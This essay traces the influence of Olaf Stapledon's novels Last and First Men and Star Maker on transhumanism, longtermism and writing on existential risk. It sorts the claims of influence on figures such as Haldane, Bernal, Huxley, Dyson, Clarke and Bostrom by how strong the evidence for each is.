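# Olaf Stapledon's influence on transhumanism and longtermism

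## What did Stapledon write about humanity's far future?

Olaf Stapledon (1886–1950) was a British philosopher, adult-education lecturer and novelist. He worked with a Quaker ambulance unit in France and Belgium from 1915 to 1919, took a doctorate in philosophy at Liverpool in 1925 and published a book on ethics in 1929. According to Wikipedia's *Olaf Stapledon*, he then turned to fiction to bring his ideas to a wider public. His two most famous novels are *Last and First Men* (1930), a history of the human race from the First World War to its extinction two billion years later, and *Star Maker* (1937), a history of the whole cosmos that also briefly covers several others.

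Many readers find the beginnings of two later movements, transhumanism and longtermism, in these books. Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to exceed their present biological and mental limits. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermists worry a good deal about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. All three terms came into use after 1930. Stapledon wrote about what they refer to, often in great detail, but didn't use the terms themselves, so any comparison has to begin with what happens in the novels.

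### Two billion years, eighteen species

The narrator of *Last and First Men* belongs to the eighteenth and last human species. He lives on Neptune and dictates the book into the brain of an English author who thinks he is writing fiction. The first six of the sixteen chapters cover the First Men, who are present-day humans. Later chapters cover much longer periods, and the fourteenth spans most of a billion years.

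Stapledon printed five time charts to orient the reader. According to the blog post *day 2331 human nature* (2007), the fourth runs from the formation of the Earth, which he put at two billion years ago, to the death of the last human species two billion years from now. Several timelines he sketched for his books survive among his papers at the University of Liverpool, according to the historian of science William Ashworth.

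Ten of the eighteen human species evolve over this span, and earlier species engineer the other eight as their successors.

| Species | World | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| First | Earth | evolution |
| Second | Earth | evolution, some 10 million years after the First Men wreck the planet |
| Third | Earth | evolution, after the wars with Mars |
| Fourth (the Great Brains) | Earth | design, by the Third Men |
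| Fifth | Earth, then Venus | design, by the Great Brains |
| Sixth | Venus | evolution, from degenerate Fifth Men |
| Seventh (the Flying Men) | Venus | design, by the Sixth Men |
| Eighth | Venus | design, by flightless offspring of the Seventh Men |
| Ninth | Neptune | design, by the Eighth Men |
| Tenth to Fifteenth | Neptune | evolution, from the animal descendants of the Ninth Men |
| Sixteenth | Neptune | design, by the Fifteenth Men |
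| Seventeenth | Neptune | design, by the Sixteenth Men |
| Eighteenth (the Last Men) | Neptune | design, by the Seventeenth Men |

In Stapledon's account, new human species usually evolve after a catastrophe. The First Men build a world state that lasts about four thousand years, then collapses after they use up Antarctica's coal. A hundred thousand years later, a new civilisation in Patagonia learns to release atomic energy, and rioters at a mine accidentally set off an explosion that makes nearly the whole planet uninhabitable. One ship's company survives in the Arctic, but it quarrels and splits up. Some of its members end up in Labrador, where their descendants degenerate into animals. The rest settle on the Siberian coast and engrave everything they can remember of physics, biology and history on stone tablets, a job their children come to loathe. The Siberian settlement's population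 falls as low as two men and one woman.

The Second Men appear ten million years later. They are larger and kinder than their ancestors and live to about 190. They also nearly go extinct, first from a plague that clever monkeys spread in infected nuts, and much later in wars with Martian invaders that ruin both Earth and Mars. The Third Men evolve from the survivors.

### The Great Brains

The Third Men are small, six-fingered and not much interested in theory. Their great art is breeding and reshaping living things, and they eventually apply it to themselves. One group argues that machines already outclass the human hand but nothing will ever outclass the human brain, so they should breed a man who is nearly all brain. They breed selectively and alter the hereditary material in germ cells, the fertilised egg and the growing body. Their first viable product, a brain twelve feet across with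 a vestigial body underneath, goes mad and dies after four years.

After four centuries of failures, the experimenters get the cells of a growing brain to spread through pigeonholes in a reinforced-concrete turret about forty feet wide. An electric pump serves as the heart and a chemical factory as the gut, while a fan drives air through the lungs and the artificial voice.

This creature is biological, though a modern reader may take it for a computer. It grows from a human egg and thinks with living nerve cells, while machinery feeds it and extends its senses. It takes almost fifty years to reach the level of a bright adolescent, then surpasses all its teachers within a decade. It becomes ruler of the state, and after three thousand years it orders the creation of some ten thousand more of its kind, the Fourth Men.

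After another three thousand years of research, the Great Brains have a systematic account of nearly everything but increasingly feel that they understand none of it. They demand more labour from the Third Men, who rebel, reasoning that they can kill the Brains by cutting off their power. The Brains win with an army of human slaves whom they control by telepathy, and they kill all the other Third Men except a few laboratory specimens.

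Through thousands of years of experiments on these specimens, the Brains gradually learn that they mainly lack a body, not better brain tissue as they had assumed. Without a body, they also lack the feelings through which ordinary people come to value one another, art, or physical life. They cannot rebuild themselves so drastically, so they decide to design a being that has what they lack and to reach full knowledge through it at second hand.

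The Great Brains engineer the Fifth Men, who stand more than twice as tall as present humans, communicate by telepathy, mature at two hundred and stay vigorous for at least three thousand years. The Great Brains consider giving them unlimited life but decide against it, because they intend the species only as a transitional type and don't want it to mistake itself for the final one. The Fifth Men later fight a war with the Great Brains and destroy them, becoming the second engineered species in a row to wipe out its makers. At their height there are ten billion Fifth Men, and they spend scores of millions of years on art, science and philosophy. The narrator admires them enormously, but the destruction of two species by their own creations is a reason not to read the book as a simple endorsement of human enhancement.

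### Venus, Neptune and the seed

The Fifth Men have to leave the Earth because the Moon is going to fall on it. They estimate that they have less than ten million years. They can either remake human beings to suit another planet or remake a planet to suit human beings, and they prefer the second. Automatic stations on Venus split sea water into hydrogen and oxygen and eject the hydrogen into space, and specially designed plants then maintain the oxygen. The Fifth Men discover intelligent creatures in the ocean that live on radioactivity and fight back. The settlers exterminate them, and humanity continues to feel guilty about it on Venus. Because Venus can support only a hundred million people, the Fifth Men let their population fall to a hundredth of its former size before they move there.

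The migration succeeds, but disease and heat reduce the settlers to savagery within some thousands of years. Their stunted descendants evolve into the Sixth Men, who spend two hundred million years on islands, repeating most of the Earth's political history. They eventually design the Seventh Men, winged people hardly heavier than a large bird and probably the happiest in the book. When more and more of the Seventh Men's infants are born unable to fly, the fliers spare the cleverest to do research. This flightless caste takes over the planet, and the last million or so fliers choose to die together in a volcano.

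The flightless people produce the Eighth Men, a race of engineers, who discover that a cloud of gas will hit the Sun and roast the inner planets. Neptune may escape, but no Eighth Man could bear the pressure there, so they design a Ninth species to live on it. They work in a hurry and do it badly. The Ninth Men are small, delicate versions of their makers, while the narrator thinks only a tough, stupid and fertile brute stood a chance on Neptune. They lose their civilisation and then their minds, and their descendants evolve into grazing animals, predators and rabbit-like animals. About three hundred million years after the solar collision, one of the rabbit-like animals moves into the scrub, begins to use its forepaws as hands, and eventually becomes the Tenth Men.

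After roughly three hundred million more years, evolution produces the Fifteenth Men, who design their own successors, the Sixteenth. The Sixteenth Men learn to steer Neptune into new orbits, then work for a hundred million years to develop a type of brain that can fuse with others into a single mind. The Seventeenth Men have such brains, but also flaws too subtle for their makers to understand, and after a few hundred thousand years they replace themselves with the Eighteenth. The narrator places the move to Neptune at the midpoint of human history, about a billion years from either end, and says humanity makes anything like steady progress only in the last four hundred million years.

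There are a million million Last Men, and on rare occasions they all wake together as one racial mind. They plan to move Neptune inward as the Sun cools, and they dream of settling the galaxy. Then a nearby star begins to burn itself up for unknown reasons, and its radiation sets off the same process in the Sun. The Last Men have perhaps thirty thousand years left and no way to escape. They respond with an artificial dust so fine that sunlight would push it between the stars. On a suitable world, its particles might combine into spores of life with an inbuilt bias towards intelligence.

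The Last Men think their chance of success is very small. In an epilogue set twenty thousand years later, the radiation has damaged their brains and broken up their society. Fewer than twenty of several hundred launching stations have been able to operate, and the scattering has scarcely begun. Stapledon never reveals whether any of the seed takes root.

### *Star Maker*

*Star Maker* opens with an Englishman who sits on a hill at night, looks at the stars, and finds that he has left his body and is flying among them. The MIT Press Reader's *The Man Who Saw Humanity From Two Billion Years Away* traces both novels to a similar vision Stapledon had one night on the Western Front. As he lay looking up at the Milky Way, he saw himself soaring past the planets with his cousin Agnes, whom he later married.

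The traveller comes to a planet much like the Earth, where his mind merges with an inhabitant's. The two travel on together, and minds from other worlds join them. In the history they observe, minds merge on a larger scale. Telepathy links the individuals of a world into one mind, then the worlds of a galaxy, and eventually a single mind of the cosmos forms, which the traveller shares. Stars and nebulae also turn out to be intelligent.

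In *Star Maker*, the galaxy's civilisations surround their suns with light traps as they mature, so they can use all the escaping light. Such a shell or swarm of structures, which captures most of a star's energy, is now usually called a Dyson sphere, the term SFcrowsnest's review of the novel also uses. The physicist Freeman Dyson, for whom it is named, got the idea from the novel. In his preface, Stapledon credits certain ideas about artificial planets to J. D. Bernal's short book *The World, the Flesh, and the Devil*.

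*Star Maker by Olaf Stapledon*, a review by elikpwilliam, describes the three time charts in *Star Maker*. The first covers a hundred billion years, from the first stars to the death of the last galaxy. The second covers five hundred billion years, from the creation of the universe to its final stillness, with the present two hundred billion years in. Humanity's two-billion-year history would take up 0.4 per cent of that line. The third chart is a wheel whose spokes are the histories of separate universes and whose hub is eternity.

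The narrator of *Last and First Men* (1930) says the cosmos lasts a hundred million million years, two hundred times as long as in the later *Star Maker*. Stapledon called the charts in *Star Maker* "very sketchy", and the numbers are probably best read as a way to make the reader feel small.

In *Star Maker*, the cosmic mind briefly meets the creator of the universe, the Star Maker, at what Stapledon calls the supreme moment. The Star Maker examines the universe as an artist examines a piece of work, without love for it or feeling for the suffering in it. It is one of a great many universes. The traveller then sees the others in a dream, from a toy universe that consists only of music to an ultimate cosmos far beyond this one. The chapter headings "Immature Creating" and "Mature Creating" also fit the comparison with an artist.

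### Myth and prediction

Stapledon did not believe that any of this would happen. In the preface to *Last and First Men* he dismisses prophecy as futile except in the simplest matters and describes the book as "an essay in myth creation". He defines a true myth as a story that expresses the highest things a culture is able to admire, while staying within what that culture finds credible. To keep his own myth credible, he asked three Liverpool professors for scientific advice. He writes that his reasons for having the human race destroy itself were also aesthetic, since an adequate myth had to have room for the tragedy of a whole race. In real life he hoped that the League of Nations would succeed.

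In a foreword for American readers, Stapledon (1931) did make one claim about the actual future in his own voice. He wrote that humanity was entering a major crisis, and that whether it had any future at all depended on events in the next half-century. One reason he gave was that people were acquiring new and dangerous instruments for controlling their environment and their own nature. There is therefore a fairly good basis for citing him as someone who thought, in 1931, that human extinction within a lifetime was a real possibility, but little basis for citing him as a forecaster of eighteen human species.

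### Four grades of evidence

Later writers can resemble Stapledon without having taken anything from him, so claims about his influence need sorting by the evidence behind them.

- An acknowledged debt is a case where a writer says that an idea came from Stapledon, or where documents show it.
- A named precursor is a case where a writer lists Stapledon as a forerunner without saying that an idea came from him.
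- A common source is an earlier text on which both Stapledon and a later writer drew.
- A likeness of ideas is a resemblance for which nobody has found evidence of transmission.

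## Which transhumanists and scientists drew on him?

Many of the transhumanist ideas in *Last and First Men* were already in print when Stapledon wrote it. Two widely read British scientists, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, had published them in the 1920s. A later writer could have got the idea of redesigned bodies or linked brains from either man instead, so most claims about Stapledon's influence depend on what he added.

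### Haldane and Bernal

Haldane's *Daedalus* (1924) forecasts how biology will change society. *Cosmos-Politanism*, Bell and Taillandier's 2024 history of transhumanist political thought, highlights his suggestion that selective breeding might one day change human character as quickly as politicians change institutions. He also expected embryos to grow outside the womb. His 1927 essay "The Last Judgment" tells the history of humanity from the viewpoint of its descendants on Venus, forty million years from now.

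Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) is about machinery as much as biology. He imagined that people would spend their first 60 to 120 years in ordinary bodies, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons would then replace their organs with mechanical parts, and electrical links between brains would eventually produce what he called a "multiple individual", which could outlive any of its members.

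The overlap with Stapledon is large.

| Idea | Haldane or Bernal | Stapledon |
|---|---|---|
| Remote descendants tell the story | Haldane: from Venus | *Last and First Men*: from Neptune |
| People live for three thousand years | Haldane: by the year five million | the Fifth Men |
| The Moon ruins the Earth and humanity moves to Venus | Haldane: after people overuse tidal power | the Fifth Men |
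| Breeders make small people for a heavy planet | Haldane: for Jupiter | the Ninth Men, for Neptune |
| Machines keep a brain alive | Bernal: a brain in a cylinder | the Great Brains |
| Many minds join into one | Haldane: by telepathy; Bernal: by electrical links | the Last Men; *Star Maker* |
| People live on artificial worlds | Bernal: hollowed-out asteroids | *Star Maker* |

"The Last Judgment" matches *Last and First Men* so closely, down to the three-thousand-year lives, that it's hard to believe Stapledon hadn't read it. Bernal's influence is less clear, because his book came out only a year before Stapledon's, which left little time to borrow from it. Literary Hub's *Early Visions of Transhumanism Were… Wild* compares Bernal's brain in a cylinder to the Great Brains, but wrongly dates both books to the same year. It also traces Bernal's ideas to the science fiction of his day, including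 a story in *Amazing Stories* about a visitor from the future who lives in a glass case wired to machinery. Disembodied brains and heads were a fairly common idea by 1930, and Stapledon could have picked it up almost anywhere. In the preface to *Star Maker*, however, he credits Bernal for the artificial planets.

Stapledon's diaries also offer some evidence. Boyarkina (2025), in *Posthumanism and Transhumanism in Last and First Men by Olaf Stapledon*, writes that entries in them "hint" at the influence of Haldane, Bernal and Huxley. She doesn't quote the entries, and it isn't clear which Huxley she means, because she has just mentioned both Julian, the biologist, and his brother Aldous, whose *Brave New World* appeared two years after *Last and First Men*. The diaries also mention dinners where Stapledon and the novelist Naomi Mitchison discussed their work. Mitchison was Haldane's sister,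 so ideas could plausibly have passed between him and Stapledon through her, but Boyarkina gives no dates for the dinners, and they could have come after the novel.

Other scholars are more definite. Boyarkina quotes Sherryl Vint, who says Stapledon took the idea of engineered species from *Daedalus*. (Vint counts the Fourth to the Ninth Men as engineered, although the Sixth evolved.) Bell and Taillandier say he drew "heavily" on both scientists. Haldane's influence is very likely, but I would want a dated diary entry that names one of his essays before calling it proven.

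The group minds also came partly from Stapledon's own interest in telepathy. According to Boyarkina, he attended meetings of a circle that studied it and gave talks about it. In an unpublished manuscript, he hoped that people might one day communicate as perfectly as the cells of a body do, and so "imagine" themselves together into one soul.

Much of *Last and First Men* has no obvious model in Haldane or Bernal. Neither wrote about a long succession of human species that keep collapsing and starting again, or about a giant intellect that discovers intelligence isn't enough. Bernal did worry that enhanced humans might dominate or exterminate the unmodified, and he saw space colonies as a way to keep the two groups apart. A later writer who borrows the rise and fall of whole species is therefore probably borrowing from Stapledon, directly or indirectly. A writer interested only in longer lives,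 better brains and space colonies could have taken all of these ideas from Haldane and Bernal.

### Julian Huxley's note

Julian Huxley, the first head of UNESCO, popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s and wrote an admiring note on *Last and First Men*. He is a possible link between the novel and the movement, but his admiration doesn't establish that he got the idea from the book.

The dates count against this. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) reproduces two graphs that Huxley drew in 1917, thirteen years before the novel. They show evolutionary progress speeding up at a critical point where mental abilities start to matter more for survival than bodily ones. Huxley was already developing his own account of evolution, with mind at its centre. He sketched transhumanism itself in February 1951, more than twenty years after the novel came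 out, as what he called a new religion for the future.

Huxley's transhumanism is also quite unlike *Last and First Men*. Critical Posthumanism quotes his 1951 definition, "humanity attempting to overcome its limitations and to arrive at fuller fruition", which Stapledon could have accepted. But *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) quotes a 1957 passage in which Huxley describes "man remaining man, but transcending himself", whereas Stapledon's man becomes seventeen other species. Huxley also left the settlement of other planets to the remote future and ruled out a split of humanity into separate lines, as Bell and Taillandier point out. He even thought the roundness of the Earth helped to unify humanity spiritually. Most of Stapledon's novel is about other planets and new species.

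Huxley and Stapledon both drew on Haldane. Huxley and Haldane helped to unite genetics with the theory of evolution, and Huxley took up Haldane's idea of growing embryos outside the womb. The index to Dunér's book has more than thirty entries for Haldane and three for Stapledon, two of them in a section on the transhumanists who came after Huxley. The note proves that Huxley read the novel and liked it, but Haldane's influence better explains the ideas Huxley and Stapledon have in common.

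### Two histories of transhumanism

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher later known for his arguments about the value of the long-term future, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In his 2005 history of the movement, he names Stapledon twice, both times in the same paragraph. Bostrom writes that Haldane's *Daedalus* set off a chain of discussions about the future, including Bernal's book, the works of Stapledon ("a philosopher and science fiction author"), and a pessimistic reply to Haldane by Bertrand Russell. He also credits Stapledon and H. G. Wells with making many readers think about how humanity might evolve.

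Bostrom names Stapledon as a precursor and credits him with influencing the reading public, but never says that he himself or any other transhumanist took a particular idea from Stapledon. He gives *Brave New World* a long paragraph to itself but doesn't name any of Stapledon's books. His reference list includes Haldane, Bernal and Russell but not Stapledon. He describes Robert Ettinger, who launched the idea of freezing the dead for later revival, as continuing a tradition "started by Haldane and Bernal".

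Bell and Taillandier give Stapledon a more prominent place, opening with an epigraph from 1932 in which he predicts that the people of the future will probably see us as "quaint prehistoric monkeys". But they don't mention him in the main text. There they treat the work of Haldane and Bernal as "foundational for modern transhumanism", and they add in a note that the transhumanist sociologist James Hughes calls his fellow transhumanists "descendants of Haldane".

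Stapledon appears again only in another endnote, where Bell and Taillandier credit him with the most ambitious socialist transhumanist vision of the interwar period. They add there that he drew heavily on Bernal and Haldane. He is absent elsewhere partly because they chose to follow three pairs of thinkers and don't claim to be exhaustive. Still, they name nobody who took an idea from him, and neither does Bostrom.

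### Freeman Dyson

The physicist Freeman Dyson has the best-documented debt to Stapledon. In a 1960 paper in *Science*, he argued that any alien civilisation we might detect would probably be millions of years old. By then, population pressure would have raised its demand for energy to the entire output of its star, so it would have surrounded the star with collectors. Astronomers could look for the infrared radiation that the collectors would give off as waste heat.

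Dyson repeatedly credited Stapledon with the idea of the collectors. In his memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979), he writes that science fiction writers had wrongly treated him as the inventor. He had found the idea in a tattered copy of *Star Maker* that he picked up at Paddington Station in 1945, and he quotes its passage about light traps. SF Encyclopedia's *Dyson, Freeman J* says he also proposed "Stapledon sphere" as a better name, and Live Science's *'Dyson sphere' legacy* reports an interview in which he called "Dyson sphere" a misnomer.

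In a June 1998 interview, published as Web of Stories' *The Dyson sphere*, Dyson mentioned Stapledon after the conversation had moved on to taking planets apart. He had just explained that a civilisation could spin a planet faster and faster until its equator flew off and the whole planet became a disc, which would supply material for large-scale engineering. When the interviewer remarked that few other people would have dreamt of such a thing, Dyson replied, "I got that idea from Olaf Stapledon". The memoir is therefore better evidence of Stapledon's influence on the sphere.

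Stapledon may not have been the first to think along these lines, since Bernal had suggested in 1929 that people would turn stars into efficient heat engines. But Dyson acknowledged Stapledon's influence by naming the book and the passage. He took from it an idea about how to use a star, and added the search for infrared radiation himself. None of this required a view on whether people should redesign themselves, so the strongest case of Stapledon's influence on a scientist is only loosely connected with transhumanism.

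### Clarke and other novelists

In *Last and first man of vision*, a Times Higher Education review of Robert Crossley's biography of Stapledon, Arthur C. Clarke recalls finding *Last and First Men* in the public library at Minehead in 1931. He endorses the statement on the dust jacket that no other book had a greater influence on his life, and calls Stapledon one of his two gods, along with Wells. In an earlier account, he dated the discovery to 1930 and said the book's vistas of hundreds of millions of years, with whole races rising and falling, had changed his outlook on the universe and influenced much of his writing. After the Second World War, as chairman of the British Interplanetary Society, he invited Stapledon to lecture on the social and biological side of space exploration.

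Clarke also acknowledged a debt to Stapledon, though more for a sense of scale than for any single invention. This debt matters to the history of transhumanism because Bostrom names Clarke among the writers who explored transhumanist themes after the war, when those themes appeared mainly in science fiction. Readers could have absorbed many of Stapledon's ideas through Clarke without knowing it. They could have absorbed Bernal's too, since Clarke called *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* "the most brilliant attempt at scientific prediction ever made", so an enhanced human in a Clarke novel could come from either writer.

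The evidence that Stapledon influenced other fiction varies a lot. In The MIT Press Reader, the novelist Matthew De Abaitua connects the superhuman mutant in *Odd John* (1935) with the X-Men, and the falling Moon in *Last and First Men* with Neal Stephenson's *Seveneves*. Without a statement from the later writers, these are only similarities. His example of Jorge Luis Borges is stronger. Borges reviewed Stapledon and cited a section of *Star Maker* about a creature that takes every possible course of action at once, with each choice creating a new dimension of time. The scholar Dominic Moran has traced its influence on Borges's 1941 story "The Garden of Forking Paths".

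### Vinge, Dick and the machines

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, did much to popularise the technological singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than humans will soon change the world beyond prediction. In his 1993 essay on the subject, he cites *Star Maker* as an example of how science fiction writers could once set such fantasies millions of years in the future. He thought they no longer could, because he expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Vinge uses Stapledon mainly as a contrast. Stapledon's Great Brains need thousands of years to design their successors, while Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after the first superhuman machine.

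Steven Dick, a historian of astronomy, argued in a 2003 paper on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence that people who think about alien civilisations should reason over millions or billions of years, an approach he called "Stapledonian". Many stars are far older than the Sun, so other civilisations could be far older than ours. Culture changes much faster than biology, and Dick assumed that a society able to improve its intelligence would do so. He concluded that most intelligence in the universe may by now be artificial.

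Dick openly credits Stapledon with a way of thinking, so the long view counts as an acknowledged debt, but Dick's conclusion does not. Stapledon's most advanced humans are still made of living tissue, and when the Great Brains try to improve on themselves, they decide that they need a body.

A more ambitious claim is that Stapledon's group minds influenced two pioneers of computing, the statistician I. J. Good and the engineer Paul Baran. The source usually given is *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a history of machine intelligence by Freeman Dyson's son George. It discusses all three men, but that doesn't establish that Stapledon influenced the other two, and the ideas match poorly. Good's best-known proposal, from 1965, was that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better machines, setting off an "intelligence explosion". That is closer to Stapledon's engineered successors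 than to his group minds. Baran designed communications networks with no central point, so that they could survive a nuclear attack. Such a network is a little like a telepathic world mind, but engineers had military reasons to want it. Unless a statement by Good or Baran crediting Stapledon turns up, the connection is only a similarity of ideas.

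## Do writers on existential risk and longtermism cite him?

### Churchill's unnamed book

The earliest known case is Winston Churchill's essay on the dangers of science, "Fifty Years Hence", which uses *Last and First Men* without naming the book or its author. *The Strand* published the essay in December 1931, and Churchill included it the next year in his book *Thoughts and Adventures*. Near the end, he writes, "I read a book the other day" (Teaching American History, *Fifty Years Hence*, 1931), and says that it followed mankind from the birth of the solar system to its extinction. In his summary, fifteen or sixteen races of men rose and fell over tens of millions of years, and the last had mastered nature, travelled between the planets and could look back over the whole past.

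The literary scholar Paul Alkon identified the book in *Winston Churchill's Imagination* (2006). Langworth credits him with the discovery in *How Olaf Stapledon Inspired Churchill's Vision* and reports finding no letters between Churchill and Stapledon in the Churchill Archives. The identification therefore rests on the summary alone, but it's hard to think of another book from those years that fits. Stapledon has eighteen species, so Churchill was probably writing from memory.

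Churchill gives his warning in the essay before he mentions the novel, although Langworth presents it as something he drew from the novel. Churchill predicts nuclear energy at least a million times more powerful than coal, workers grown under glass and stunted so that they want only to tend machines, and tyrants who can dictate their subjects' wishes. He argues that human power has grown far faster than human virtue, and that it would be better to halt material progress than to be mastered by it. Some futures seem to him so bad that a collision with a wandering star "might be a merciful deliverance".

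Churchill brings in the novel only after this, to argue that even complete success wouldn't be enough. The last race has everything science could give it, and he asks what it knows about the purpose of life that we don't. Stapledon had already raised much the same objection in the book, through the Great Brains.

Churchill didn't need Stapledon for the warning. He had published "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" in 1924, six years before the novel. The International Churchill Society (2016) treats that essay as a key text for his doubts about scientific progress. Churchill mentions Karel Čapek's play about robots when discussing the artificial workers. Like Stapledon in his 1931 foreword for American readers, he thought the next fifty years would be critical and worried about new powers over human nature. But these fears were common by then, and Churchill could easily have reached the same view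 without seeing the American edition.

Churchill mainly feared that humanity would survive in a degraded form, and worried less about extinction. The International Churchill Society (2013) compares this part of the essay with Orwell's *1984*. Existential risk includes that kind of permanent loss too, so Churchill can reasonably be called a precursor of the field. There is good evidence that he read Stapledon, but rather weak evidence that the novel changed his mind.

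### Two longtermist papers

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly important because so many people could live in the future, which became one of longtermism's founding arguments. Stapledon's name does not appear in the paper's text or its fifteen notes.

Bostrom certainly knew of Stapledon, since he named him in his history of transhumanism two years after *Astronomical Waste*. One of the notes in *Astronomical Waste* also cites Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay on the singularity, which mentions *Star Maker*. The paper opens with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms", and a reader of *Star Maker* may well think of the light traps that its civilisations build to stop this waste. But Bostrom had closer sources, including a manuscript by Robert Bradbury on "Matrioshka brains" (nested Dyson spheres that work as a single computer), which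 he cites for the computing power of a star. Anyone who had read Bradbury or Dyson could have written that opening without reading Stapledon.

*The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021), doesn't name Stapledon either, in the text or in about ten pages of references. It cites Bostrom's paper and Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis as precedents for its argument.

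Greaves and MacAskill do cite much older writers for particular steps in their argument. They cite Henry Sidgwick (1890), Frank Ramsey (1928) and Arthur Pigou (1932) for the view that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, and Alan Turing and I. J. Good for the idea that advanced AI could be a turning point in history. Ramsey and Pigou published within two years of *Last and First Men*, so the book's age doesn't explain why they left Stapledon out. More likely, they had no use for a novel. They needed estimates of how long the Earth will stay habitable and how many people it could support, which they could get from astronomers and demographers.

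In a footnote, Greaves and MacAskill use "human" for any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they belong to another species or aren't biological. Stapledon similarly calls all eighteen of his species "Men", including the ones that are nearly all brain. The ideas are similar, but there is no sign that the footnote draws on Stapledon.

Two papers that don't mention Stapledon are not enough to show that longtermist writing as a whole omits him. Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) are just as central, and the two books have far more room for history. Only a search of the full texts and notes of these works could show whether they omit him too.

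### Ćirković and Sandberg

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković names Stapledon in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a survey of the scientific study of how stars, galaxies and the universe will end. He writes that Wells and Stapledon "captured the minds and imaginations of working scientists", and particularly influenced those, such as Bernal, who began to think seriously about the far future in the 1920s.

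The dates make this impossible in Stapledon's case. Ćirković dates Bernal's book to 1929 and *Last and First Men* to 1931, the year of its American edition, and the British edition also came out after Bernal's book, in 1930. Ćirković names Stapledon as a precursor, though he slightly misplaces him, but his list of early works has two entries for Haldane, one for Bernal and none for Stapledon. The list also includes *The Phenomenon of Man* by the priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, which Ćirković thinks is plainly outside the field but includes because it influenced people in it.

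The opening estimate in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* also comes from Ćirković, in *Cosmological Forecast and Its Practical Significance* (2002). It states that at least 10^46 potential human lives are lost for every century of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies.

Ćirković supposes that humanity will one day use the energy of the whole supercluster to process information, and that until then the supercluster's starlight goes to waste. He estimates how much information processing a century of that starlight could have powered at 10 per cent efficiency, then divides the result by Dyson's estimate of the information in one human being. Bostrom thought it too generous to assume that all this energy was usable, and calculated lower figures.

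Ćirković's 2002 paper doesn't mention Stapledon, and its epigraph comes from Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*. But Ćirković cites Dyson's 1960 paper and describes his own estimate as a natural extension of Dyson's thinking about energy collectors. Since Dyson got the idea of the collectors from *Star Maker*, it can be traced from Stapledon through Dyson and Ćirković to the first page of *Astronomical Waste*.

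Stapledon's influence through Dyson is limited, though. Dyson passed on an engineering idea about how much energy a civilisation could use, and his 1960 argument didn't depend on any claim that unused starlight is a moral loss. Ćirković and Bostrom had to add that claim, and neither needed to have read *Star Maker* to do so.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, is probably closest to Stapledon in subject matter. His long-running book project *Grand Futures* is about the largest things civilisations could achieve within the laws of physics. In a 2013 paper, he and Stuart Armstrong worked out how humanity might send probes to other galaxies using energy from a Dyson sphere built from the planet Mercury. Greaves and MacAskill cite that paper as evidence that space settlement is feasible, so their argument also has a distant link to Stapledon's light traps.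 However, sharing Stapledon's interest in enormous projects isn't the same as acknowledging his influence.

### Older and rival precursors

Historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan wrote *X-Risk*. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk* introduces the book as an account of how people gradually came to see humanity's potential as both enormous and fragile. Moynihan dates the start of this change to well before Stapledon.

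*Existential risk and human extinction* (Moynihan, 2020) traces the idea of human extinction to the Enlightenment. Before then, Moynihan argues, two beliefs had made the permanent loss of a species almost unthinkable: the principle of plenitude, which holds that everything that can exist will exist, and the belief that the universe is inherently moral. Three sciences then made extinction a practical question. Geologists found evidence of past catastrophes, demographers treated humanity as one vulnerable species among others, and probability theory let people reason about remote dangers. If Moynihan is right, the basic idea had been in circulation for more than a century before Stapledon wrote, so he cannot have been twentieth-century writers' only source for it.

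Stapledon might have a stronger claim to originality for recognizing how long the future could be, but Moynihan's other candidates include the American geologist Thomas Chamberlin and the British astronomer James Jeans. In the nineteenth century, the physicist Lord Kelvin had calculated that the Sun couldn't keep supporting life for many more millions of years unless it had some unknown source of heat. Chamberlin objected in 1899 that atoms might contain enormous stores of energy, which would remove Kelvin's limit on both the past and the future.

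In the late 1920s, Jeans supposed, as a gloomy estimate, that humanity might last another two billion years, about as long as the Earth had already existed. He wrote that if the human race were a person with a seventy-year lifespan, it would now be three days old.

Stapledon's fourth time chart also runs for two billion years on either side of the present. Jeans was one of Britain's best-known popular writers on astronomy, so Stapledon may well have got the scale of *Last and First Men* from him, though the matching round number doesn't prove it. Jeans also sounds more like a longtermist than Stapledon does. Greaves and MacAskill compare humanity to "an imprudent teenager" whose choices will shape the rest of its life, and say that if its story were a novel we would be on the first page. Jeans makes nearly the same point with his three-day-old baby. Stapledon's narrator speaks at the end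 of the story, when humanity is about to die and nobody can do much about it.

Stapledon's admirers haven't written much about the connection either. Matthew De Abaitua's introduction to a new edition of *Last and First Men*, which The MIT Press Reader adapted, links him to the idea of the Anthropocene, the proposed geological age in which humans have left traces in the rocks, but doesn't mention longtermism or existential risk. The 2025 studies by Boyarkina and Dunér are about posthumanism and transhumanism.

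### The critics' genealogy

Some critics of longtermism trace it to transhumanism, and through transhumanism to early twentieth-century eugenics. Longtermism grew out of effective altruism, which Gleiberman, in *Effective Altruism*, calls "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". In Gleiberman's account, the leaders and funders of effective altruism first presented transhumanism as a humanitarian effort to save lives, then built it into the movement under the name of longtermism.

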